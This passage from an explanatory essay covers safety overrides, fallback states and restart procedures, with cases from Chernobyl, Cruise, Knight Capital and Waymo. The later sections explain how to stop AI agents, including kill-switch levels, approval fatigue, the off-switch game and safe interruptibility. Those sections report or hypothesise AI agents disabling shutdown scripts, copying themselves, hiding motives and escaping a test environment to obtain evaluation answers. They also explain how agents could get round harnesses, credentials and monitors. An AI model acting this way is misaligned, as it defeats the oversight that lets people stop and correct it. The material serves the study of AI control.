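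An attacker who controlled such a system could cause needless trips, or could disable the trips and then use the ordinary controls to create a hazard. Multiplying the probability of a demand by the probability of a failure would no longer be valid, because the same person would be causing both. Someone who had taken over both the control loop and the trip on Goteti's pressure vessel could make them fail together. Only the relief valve would still be independent, because it is mechanical and has no software to attack.

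The same reasoning applies to an AI agent with access to the computer that programs the safety controllers. The agent might change the controllers by mistake or because an attacker had manipulated its instructions. The same mistake or attack could then both create the hazard and remove the protection against it. Without this access, the agent can still receive readings from the safety system through a one-way device.

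### How more demands lead to more accidents

A fully independent override with no bypasses still leaves some risk. At low demand rates, as on Goteti's vessel, the frequency of hazardous events is approximately the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* limits the λT/2 formula for that probability to systems with no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands per test interval.

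At higher rates, the calculation has to follow what happens after the override fails. Suppose that it fails with a time u left before the next test. If demands arrive at random at a rate D, the chance of at least one before the test is

1 − e^(−Du).

The failure is equally likely to come at any point between tests. Averaging over all values of u from 0 to T, and multiplying by the failure rate, gives the frequency of hazardous events:

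λ(1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)).

The table applies this to the override that fails dangerously once per million hours, or about once in 114 years.

| Demands per year | Simple formula, yearly tests | Full formula, yearly tests | Full formula, monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Once in 2,300 years | Once in 2,400 years | Once in 27,500 years |
| 1 | Once in 230 years | Once in 310 years | Once in 2,800 years |
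| 10 | Once in 23 years | Once in 127 years | Once in 355 years |
| 100 | Once in 2.3 years | Once in 115 years | Once in 130 years |

An AI that raises demands on the override from 0.1 to 10 a year makes hazardous events about 19 times as frequent. The increase is less than a hundredfold because each failure of the override leads to at most one hazardous event before somebody repairs it. The simple formula leaves out this limit, so at 100 demands a year it predicts a hazardous event every 2.3 years from an override that fails only once every 114 years.

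Frequent testing also helps much less when demands are frequent. At 0.1 demands a year, monthly tests make hazardous events more than 11 times rarer than yearly tests do, because they usually find a fault before the next demand. At 100 demands a year, monthly tests make little difference, because a demand will probably arrive within days of the fault.

Ten demands a year is not an extreme figure, since the NRC used about that number for reactor trips in its 1983 estimates. Other formulas give similar results for a protection system at that rate. The Henley-Kumamoto equation, described in Analog Devices' *Hazardous event rate*, in effect places every failure halfway between tests and gives one event in 115 years instead of 127. In *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, Hokstad considers the standard boundary between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary and derives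 a probability of failure that depends on the demand rate.

That probability can be misleading by itself. With yearly tests and 0.1 demands a year, about one demand in 240 leads to a hazardous event. With 10 demands a year, only about one in 1,270 does. The override would appear to have improved, from preventing 99.6% of hazardous events to preventing 99.9%, even though those events had become 19 times as frequent. A company that reports how often its override succeeds should therefore also report how often the AI makes it necessary.

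The full formula assumes that the first failed demand exposes the fault. At Salem it didn't, because a person intervened successfully and nobody noticed that the override had failed. The same could happen with an AI that has an attentive operator, so each successful manual intervention should prompt a check on whether the automatic protection should have acted first.

### Hazards outside the override's coverage

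The ceiling of one event in 114 years applies only to hazards that the override can detect and stop. Other hazards, such as the toxic by-product that forms at normal pressure, can cause harm even when the override is working, so the harm from them rises in proportion to how often the AI fails.

Suppose one in 1,000 dangerous situations is outside the override's coverage. With 0.1 dangerous situations a year, an uncovered one occurs once in 10,000 years, and most of the remaining risk comes from failures of the override. With 10 a year, an uncovered one occurs once in 100 years, slightly more often than override failures cause an accident, which is once in 127 years. With 100 a year, an uncovered one occurs once in ten years. Better valves, extra channels and more frequent tests would not make uncovered situations less frequent.

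The one-in-1,000 share is hard to estimate for a new AI. Experience with the old controller may not help, because the AI could fail in different ways and reach states that nobody considered when designing the trip. Reducing the number of dangerous situations is safer than relying on a very reliable override, because it also helps with hazards the override doesn't cover.

### Operating close to the trip point

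An AI can increase demands on the safety system even when it is working as designed. If a process earns more at higher pressure, a controller designed to maximize output may run it as close to the trip point as possible.

Goteti's vessel normally runs at 3 bar and trips at 3.75. Suppose each day's highest pressure follows a normal distribution around the set point, with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. Ordinary fluctuations would then reach the trip point about once in 31 years. If the AI raised the set point to 3.2 bar, they would reach it about once a year, and at 3.35 bar about eight times a year. With the override from the table and yearly tests, raising the set point from 3 to 3.35 bar would increase the frequency of hazardous events from about one in 7,100 years to one in 130 years.

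A better controller may also keep the pressure steadier. If the AI halved the standard deviation to 0.1 bar, even a set point of 3.35 bar would produce a demand only once in 86 years. That is a reasonable case for letting the controller run closer to the limit. But the result depends heavily on how often rare, large fluctuations occur, which a normal distribution may underestimate. A few months of smooth operation would not show that demands had become so rare.

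Designers can limit the problem by enforcing a maximum set point outside the AI and penalizing each demand in its objective. They should also record how often the process comes close to tripping. On the vessel, frequent peaks above 3.6 bar would warn that the AI was using up the margin, long before there were enough trips to measure their rate.

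## What the fallback leaves behind, and how normal control returns

Even a successful override leaves the plant or vehicle in an unusual condition. Someone has to keep it safe, often for much longer than the emergency lasted, and then return it to normal service, and either job can cause another accident.

### Where stopping is safe

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. If it loses power, the metal slows down and stops, and the lathe can stay off for a year without becoming any more dangerous.

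A reactor is safe after a scram only while its cooling works. A reactor that has run for a year still produces heat at about 6% of full power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day, according to a standard approximation. If full power is 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about 13 litres of water a second.

For an aircraft in flight, the nearest safe state is on a runway, perhaps an hour or more away.

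A design is fail-safe if a failure puts the system into a safe state, usually by stopping it. A fail-operational design keeps the system working after a failure, at least until it can reach a safe state. This takes more equipment. If two flight computers disagree, both may have to disconnect. With three, the two that agree can keep flying the aircraft, though a second failure could leave no reliable majority.

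The same aircraft can use both designs. On the 737 MAX, the redesigned MCAS can simply switch off, but the elevator has to keep working.

### The emergency stop button

The red stop button on factory machinery follows ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop takes priority over all the machine's other functions in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person.

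There are two ways to carry it out. A category 0 stop removes power from the machine's actuators immediately. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, then removes it. The designer chooses between them after assessing the risks. Suppose a heavy grinding wheel takes 60 seconds to coast to rest, but its motor can brake it in 4. Category 1 would end the danger 56 seconds sooner, provided that the motor's controls still work. (Machine builders also have a category 2, which leaves the power on after the stop, but they don't use it for emergency stops.)

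Some equipment may have to stay on, such as magnetic chucks, which ISO mentions and which hold a workpiece in place. If an electromagnetic chuck lost power while the workpiece was still spinning, the workpiece could fly off.

ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the effects of the stop. A button that cut all of an airliner's engines in flight could not meet this requirement. The standard excludes machines whose risk an emergency stop wouldn't reduce.

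The stop stays in force, and no start command works, until a person deliberately releases the button. Releasing it must only allow someone to start the machine with a separate control, not start the machine itself, because the person at the button may not be able to see a colleague clearing a jam on the far side. The machine's instructions must also require an inspection before the reset. Manual reset was one of the significant changes in the previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006).

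### Chernobyl's shutdown button

At the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, pressing the shutdown button could make the reactor more dangerous. The crew of the fourth reactor were running a turbine test. According to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the button at 01:23:40 on the foreman's instructions. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that the reactor's power was rising too fast. Explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds, and the control rods jammed before they were fully inserted.

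Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite below it. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with about 1.25 m of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so this strengthened the chain reaction at the bottom of the core before the absorbing section could reach it. The rods moved at about 0.4 m/s, so in three seconds they travelled 1.2 m, almost far enough for the graphite to replace all the water. Full insertion would have taken about 18 seconds.

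The effect was dangerous when most of the rods were withdrawn. Operators tracked this with a reactivity margin, measured as an equivalent number of inserted rods. The margin was normally 28 to 32. Below 26, they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation contained nothing about how a low margin could reverse the effect of the emergency protection. The rules therefore required a shutdown in the conditions that made one dangerous. A Soviet court had convicted Dyatlov over the accident, so he had an interest in blaming the designers, but the flaw in the rods was real.

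It is less certain that the rods started the runaway. It may instead have started because the cooling pumps were slowing and slightly warmer water was entering the core, so water began to boil at the bottom. In this type of reactor, steam bubbles strengthen the chain reaction. Even then, the rods would have made the runaway worse.

An earlier shutdown might not have helped. The crew had blocked an automatic shutdown that would have triggered when the turbine disconnected. According to *Part 6* of the blog *Chernobyl Critical*, studies cited by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers indicate that the block only delayed the explosion, though many people disagree. Engineers can't find a flaw like this by testing a shutdown only from normal operation, so they also have to analyse the abnormal states in which operators are most likely to need it.

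### The Cruise car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from the outside investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

| Time after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
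| 0 s | The car, travelling at 18.6 mph, wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 s | A slipping wheel causes the car to begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. If the wheel hadn't slipped, it might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

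Cruise had designed the car to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, the same kind of fallback that the UN's driving rules require. Koopman points out that the term refers only to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk may not be minimal. In this case, the car was already in the safer state after its emergency stop, but it started moving again 0.05 seconds later, too soon for any person to look at the camera images. The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The car pulled over as designed, based on a mistaken assessment of the collision.

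Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. Before it moves, the system should also establish where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made the car so quick to move because people had criticized its robotaxis for blocking traffic. Blocked traffic is a real problem, but half a minute of it is trivial next to the injuries that the second movement caused.

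### Knight Capital's rollback

Software teams often respond to a faulty update by returning to the previous version. This made the fault worse at the US stockbroker Knight Capital, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the marked orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Because of a change made in 2005, Power Peg no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete, so the server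 kept sending more orders to the market.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Marked orders kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this worsened the problem but did not say by how much. If Knight spread the orders evenly, the removal would have exposed eight times as many of them to the fault.

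In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

The rollback failed because the previous version was no longer compatible with the incoming orders. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the faulty orders whatever their cause, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that and no automatic cut-off. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the router.

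Stopping the orders didn't undo the trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it would have to buy back.

### Robotaxis that stop together

One stopped robotaxi is usually a nuisance, but the problem is more serious when a fleet shares software and remote staff, because a single event can stop many cars at once and overwhelm the staff.

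On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day.

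In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some for unrelated reasons such as ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

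Remote staff kept up with the requests until about 5 pm, when a backlog began to form. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but cars were still stuck in the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows that the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way, and another car blocked a fire crew. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

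A simple calculation shows how such a backlog can grow. Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car, so these staffing figures are invented. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 40. If each of the 829 cars asks for help once an hour, about 14 requests arrive each minute, and the staff can easily keep up. Now suppose the power cut makes each car ask after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can keep only 400 cars moving, because 400 cars make 40 requests a minute. The other 429 are stationary, and each request takes an average of

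429 / 40 = 10.7 minutes.

Doubling the staff or halving the requests would reduce the number of stationary cars to about 29. Waymo can now mark an area as having no power, so its cars request confirmation less often there. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. Fewer requests should mean fewer blocked junctions, but they also remove some human checks in unusual conditions, so the cars' software has to make good enough decisions without them.

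The other remedy is to withdraw the fleet sooner. Koopman told Newsday that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Acting early is especially important because an event that leaves cars needing remote help can also prevent them from getting it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

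Clearing a stopped fleet takes coordination. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may need to free particular cars first. ISO 13850, which covers a similar problem in factories, normally requires a stop button to cover the whole machine, but allows separate zones if stopping all the linked machinery could create new hazards. Robotaxi companies could likewise clear the routes to hospitals and fire stations first.

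Fleets have continued to stall in 2026. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) cites police reports that more than 100 cars run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March. Some passengers were inside for up to 90 minutes. *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (The Machine Record) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after fireworks on 4 July. Some ran out of power and needed towing. A waiting robotaxi still has to run its computers and sensors, so it can eventually run out of power even while stopped.

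On 18 November, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm and then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists only two cars that blocked traffic or broke down. Withdrawing cars early leaves fewer to rescue, but storms give more warning than power cuts, so this doesn't prove that Waymo has solved the problem.

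### Returning to normal control

Before restarting a system, operators need to confirm its state using evidence that doesn't come only from the controller that failed. For a chemical tank, that might mean checking the valve's actual position and reading a separate thermometer. The information also has to reach the people in charge. Cruise's remote staff apparently knew almost immediately that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the company's crisis team didn't establish this until 3:45 the next morning. Cruise kept the rest of its fleet running, and California suspended its permits three weeks later.

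The next job is to find the cause. Salem's managers restarted their reactor without noticing that the automatic trip had failed, and Knight's staff changed seven healthy servers before they understood the fault. If investigators can't find the cause, the operator should assume it is still there and restart only if other protection would be adequate when the fault recurs.

Staff must then reconcile the record of any interrupted task with what was actually done. Suppose an AI is moving 1,000 litres of liquid into an empty 1,200-litre tank, and a trip closes the valve after 400. If the AI restarts the task from the beginning, it will try to add another 1,000 litres to a tank with room for only 800. The operator has to correct the AI's record or cancel the rest of the job. Knight had a fault of this kind. One part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router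 never received that information.

Returning the system to service in stages limits the damage if the repair hasn't worked. Each stage has to be long enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 1,000 hours of driving. Ten cars driving for 10 hours have only about a 10% chance of encountering it, since

1 − e^(−100/1,000) = 0.095.

A hundred cars driving for 30 hours each have a 95% chance. The stages also have to include the conditions that caused the trouble. Knight had installed its new code over several days, but the trading programme that used it didn't begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages couldn't expose the missed server. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo resumed service the next day except where the power was still off. That was sensible, but it didn't test how the cars would cope with another power cut, which would take a simulation or a drill.

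Finally, someone with the authority to do so should approve the restart and sign a record of the evidence, the unresolved doubts and any temporary limits. If the fault returns, investigators can use the record to find out which assumption was wrong. For robotaxis, regulators hold part of this authority. In January 2026, California's utilities regulator asked whether its staff should be able to reinstate some suspended permits once a company had shown how it resolved the problem. Waymo replied that they should, and that a reinstatement should need the commissioners' approval only in unusual circumstances.

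An automatic return can still be reasonable when measurements can show that the danger has passed, as with the simulated rover whose AI regained control once the rover was far enough from an obstacle. Measurements weren't enough for Cruise's car, which had misclassified the type of collision. When the cause is unknown or someone may be hurt, a person should have to approve the restart, and the AI should not be able to reset the override itself.

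## Stopping AI agents that act through software

A stop button can halt a lathe because the lathe is in one place and needs power to turn. An AI agent that issues commands to software may run on one company's server, get its decisions from a model on another company's computers, and change data on a third company's. Anyone who wants to stop it could intervene in several places, but may not control all of them.

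### Where someone can stop an agent

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts kill switches into levels, from the hardware and buildings an AI needs to the software and communications through which it acts. The owner of each level has technical control of its switch and may not be the company that developed the AI.

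Suppose a company uses an agent to clear old files from its cloud storage. The agent's software runs on a rented server. At each step, it sends a description of the situation to a language model hosted by an AI company, receives a command and carries it out. Then the agent starts deleting live customer records.

| Where to act | Who holds the switch | How fast it usually works | What else it stops |
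|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI company | Seconds for one account | Anything else the account uses the model for |
| Credentials | The company's security staff | Seconds, or hours if old passes stay valid | Other programs with the same credentials |
| Tools | The company or its software supplier | Before the next command | Other agents that use the tool |
| Network | Network administrators | Seconds for new connections | Other traffic on the same route |
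| Cloud account | The company or the cloud provider | Minutes | Every service in the account |
| Chips | The data centre's operator | Seconds to minutes | Every job on those chips |
| Power | The data centre's operator | Seconds, if backup power goes off too | Everything on that supply |

The times are rough guides, because they depend on how each company has set up its systems.

If the AI company refuses requests from this customer's account, the agent gets no further commands from the model. Withdrawing the model would also stop the commands, but would cut off every other customer too. In either case, a deletion already in progress may continue, because the storage system can finish it without the model.

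Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that show a program has permission to do something. An operator can delete a key in seconds, but many systems exchange the key for a temporary pass and accept that pass until it expires. An agent issuing five commands a second could send 18,000 more on a pass with an hour left. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of credentials the product controls.

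The agent's tools are the functions it can use, such as the storage system's delete function. A harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, can block every deletion while still letting the agent read files. This is usually the narrowest stop, and it can take effect on the next command. However, an agent that is allowed to write and run its own programs may be able to bypass the harness and reach the storage system directly. Putting the rule in the storage system itself is safer, for the same reason that nuclear engineers connect a manual trip downstream of the equipment that might fail.

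A network administrator can block a single address or disconnect many addresses from one another. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so a connection the agent has already opened may stay open. Suspending the cloud account is more thorough, but it may also take down the company's website and the logs investigators need.

Controls could also be built into the chips. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says each data-centre chip could require an authorized message every minute and stop working without one. This would be a very large-scale watchdog timer. It could stop a runaway system without a command having to reach it, but a fault in the transmitter would also stop chips that were working properly. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar chip that runs only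 with a valid operating licence. The think tank said that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to coordinate to ensure every cutting-edge AI chip had it.

Cutting power to a server may not stop an AI agent running in the cloud. Engineers design cloud software to survive the loss of a machine, so it may restart the agent on another server within minutes. The operator therefore has to cancel the agent's job as well.

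The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader switches and coordination among their owners. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that switch, and how to check that it worked. For the agent deleting records, they should check that the number of records has stopped falling, because a message that the agent is off would not show whether a second process was still deleting them.

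### How many commands get through

Suppose the agent issues 5 commands a second. A monitor takes 10 seconds to detect the problem, a person takes 60 seconds to decide what to do, and the switch takes 5 seconds to work. The number of commands that get through is

(10 + 60 + 5) × 5 = 375.

The decision accounts for 300 of them. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that one command in 100 does irreversible harm.

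| Arrangement | Total delay | Commands | Chance of at least one irreversible command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides in 60 seconds | 75 s | 375 | 98% |
| Software decides at once | 15 s | 75 | 53% |
| Software decides at once, and the agent is limited to one command a second | 15 s | 15 | 14% |
| A person decides in 30 minutes | 1,815 s | 9,075 | Almost 100% |

A designer might limit how fast an agent can issue commands, since such a limit is simple to enforce and works even when the monitor is slow. The limit also makes the agent less useful, so the designer might apply it only to commands that change something.

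In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that the agents did so to get the answers to the hacking evaluation that OpenAI was running. After the incident, OpenAI adopted a procedure in which a monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

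OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, a 30-minute delay would have been short enough. The same delay would be far too long to stop the agent deleting records. Axios reports that OpenAI aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases, which would remove the largest part of the delay.

A company can also pause the agent first and investigate afterwards. Pausing does little harm when the work can wait, such as clearing old files, so the company can tolerate frequent false alarms. An agent directing ambulances needs a backup ready before anyone pauses it.

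All of this assumes that the monitor detects the problem. Anthropic's monitor failed to catch 20 of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Stopping an agent prevents further commands but does not undo earlier ones. Even 15 commands before the stop can be too many if one of them erases the only copy of a database. Knight Capital still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares after its router had stopped.

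Designers can make many actions reversible by delaying their final effect. A storage system can hide deleted files at once but keep them for 30 days. A bank can hold a large payment for an hour, and a mail server can wait two minutes before sending a message. The delay must last longer than the override takes. With a two-minute hold on email, the 75-second override above would leave 45 seconds to spare. A 30-second hold would expire before anyone had made a decision. The agent also must not have permission to shorten the hold or empty the folder of deleted files.

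Some actions can't be undone. Once an agent has published a password or a patient's medical record, other people may have copied it, and taking the page down doesn't retrieve the copies. For such actions, operators can either require approval in advance or not give the agent the ability to take them.

A badly timed stop can do damage too. If an agent moves customer accounts to a new database by deleting each one from the old database and then writing it to the new one, a stop between the two steps leaves the account in neither. Database engineers avoid this with transactions, which either complete every step or cancel them all. An agent that works across several companies' systems often can't use a single transaction for the whole task. Its designers should therefore order the steps to make a stop safe at any point. Here, the agent would write the account to the new database and check the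 copy before deleting the original.

### Copies and leftover programs

Stopping an agent may not stop everything it has started. The agent may have launched other agents to help with the task, or scheduled an ordinary program to run every night. That program contains no AI, so it will keep running even if the AI company withdraws the model.

All copies of an agent that relies on a hosted model need replies from that model, so the AI company can cut them all off together if it can identify their requests. There is no single place to cut off every copy of an agent whose model runs on computers that the operator doesn't control. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and nobody can recall it.

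Finding most of the copies isn't enough if the remainder can start new ones. Suppose that investigators have a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. They have a 35% chance of finding all ten:

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. He has also studied a much more speculative remedy, sending other AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue one, but someone might then have to stop those agents too.

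Operators should limit an agent's ability to copy itself beforehand. An agent that can't rent servers, create credentials or schedule programs is far easier to stop completely. A record of everything the agent starts also gives investigators a list to check.

### Approval requests that people wave through

Many agents ask a person to approve an action before carrying it out. The agent waits for a response, so the person doesn't have to interrupt it while it runs 5 commands a second. This safeguard works only if the person reads the request.

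Suppose an agent submits 200 requests a day for approval and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reading them properly, at 30 seconds each, takes 100 minutes a day. A reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time and will meet a dangerous request only about once every five days. Daily experience therefore doesn't correct the habit, which is often called approval fatigue. Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. In a 2006 review of earlier studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, which is partly why the habit forms.

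If 2% of the agent's actions are hard to reverse, the company can require approval only for those and let the others go ahead under automatic limits. The reviewer then gets four requests a day and could spend five minutes on each while still saving 80 minutes. The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly, and the agent shouldn't do the sorting.

An agent's request for approval can also mislead the reviewer by mistake. If the model has misclassified the customer database as unused, the agent may describe a command that deletes it as "Remove unused files". The reviewer needs the exact command, the number of records it affects and whether anyone can restore them, and this information should come from the storage system.

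A company can measure approval fatigue by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that can't take effect. If reviewers approve three in ten of these test requests, the company can estimate how often they would approve a real one. It couldn't estimate this from the total number of approvals.

### The prospect of being stopped

Unlike a valve, an AI agent can behave differently when it has information about a planned shutdown. Suppose an agent has instructions to finish a report, and its files include a script that will shut it down at five o'clock. Editing the script would make the report more likely to get finished, so an agent searching for ways to complete the task may find this one, even without anything like a fear of death. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to disable the off switch, copy themselves and hide their motives.

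Researchers have looked for conditions under which an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch enabled. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models this as a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can disable the switch and act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

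Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The robot's aim is to benefit the human, but it can't tell which case it is in. Acting without asking is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the human can judge the action perfectly, they allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

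The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human has information that it lacks.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever case it is. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Deferring is worth more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time, deferring is worth 3.2, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

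Whether the robot should defer depends on its own confidence as well as the human's judgment. If it gives the action a 95% chance of being good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so deferring is better only if the human's error rate, *e*, is below about 9.5%. At 100% confidence, deferring is never better, and any human error makes it worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore argue for designing agents that remain uncertain about what people want. Their result depends on that uncertainty and on the human being at least somewhat rational.

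The same calculation applies to approval fatigue. If a reviewer approves every action, good or bad, deferring is worth 4, the same as not asking. If asking also causes a delay that reduces the value by 1, deferring is worth 3, which gives the robot an incentive to stop asking.

### Objections to the off-switch game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too certain of the goal and knows that the human is irrational has less incentive to defer to the human, but one that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful. A designer would have to find a balance between too much certainty and too little, and keep it as the robot learned more.

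Researchers also disagree about the mathematics. The 2017 paper recasts the problem so that chance first sets the value of the action, which the human observes and the robot doesn't. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes this as more rigorous than the original but artificial. It shows that in its own version, where the human sends the robot a message, the human has no incentive to lie. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, though a tired reviewer can still mislead a robot by accident.

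A more serious difficulty is that the robot in the game is trying to benefit the human. Suppose faulty training has instead produced a robot that values the action at +10 in every case. Acting without asking is worth 10 to this robot, while deferring to a perfect judge is worth only 8, because the judge stops the action one time in five. The robot scores higher by disabling the switch, however good the human's judgment is. The game shows why a robot with the right goal and the right uncertainty would accept being switched off, but it gives no method for producing such a robot or for checking that a company has one.

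### Learning from interruptions

An AI can also learn to avoid its off switch during training, without reasoning about shutdown. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but when it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it inside.

Suppose fetching a box is worth 10 points and sorting is worth 6, and a person interrupts half of the trips outside, which then earn nothing. The average trip earns

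0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

A robot that learns from this average will stay indoors, although its owner wants it to fetch boxes whenever the weather is dry. The interruptions, which were meant to keep the robot safe, have changed what it learned. In another setting, the same process could teach a robot to avoid places where people can interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. Whether an agent has this property can depend on one detail of its learning algorithm. A common method called Sarsa values each step according to the action the robot takes next, even if a person forced that action, so it learns the value of 5. Another method, Q-learning, values each step according to the best action available next. At the warehouse door, that action is still to fetch the box,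 so Q-learning learns the value of 10 and the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that a modified version of Sarsa can be too.

The guarantee covers the robot's eventual behavior, but a real robot makes a limited number of trips. The guarantee also requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, and to complete some trips uninterrupted so that it can learn what they are worth. Developers train many language-model agents with methods that learn from the actions the model took. These methods resemble Sarsa more than Q-learning, so the result doesn't automatically apply to these agents.

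An agent that ignores interruptions can also keep repeating the behavior that made them necessary. The robot keeps walking into the rain, and somebody has to fetch it each time. Similarly, the simulated pendulum controllers that learned only from the backup's replacement commands kept attempting unrecoverable commands in every test run. A designer may want an agent to learn that an action was dangerous without also learning to avoid whoever stopped it, and safe interruptibility doesn't separate those two lessons.

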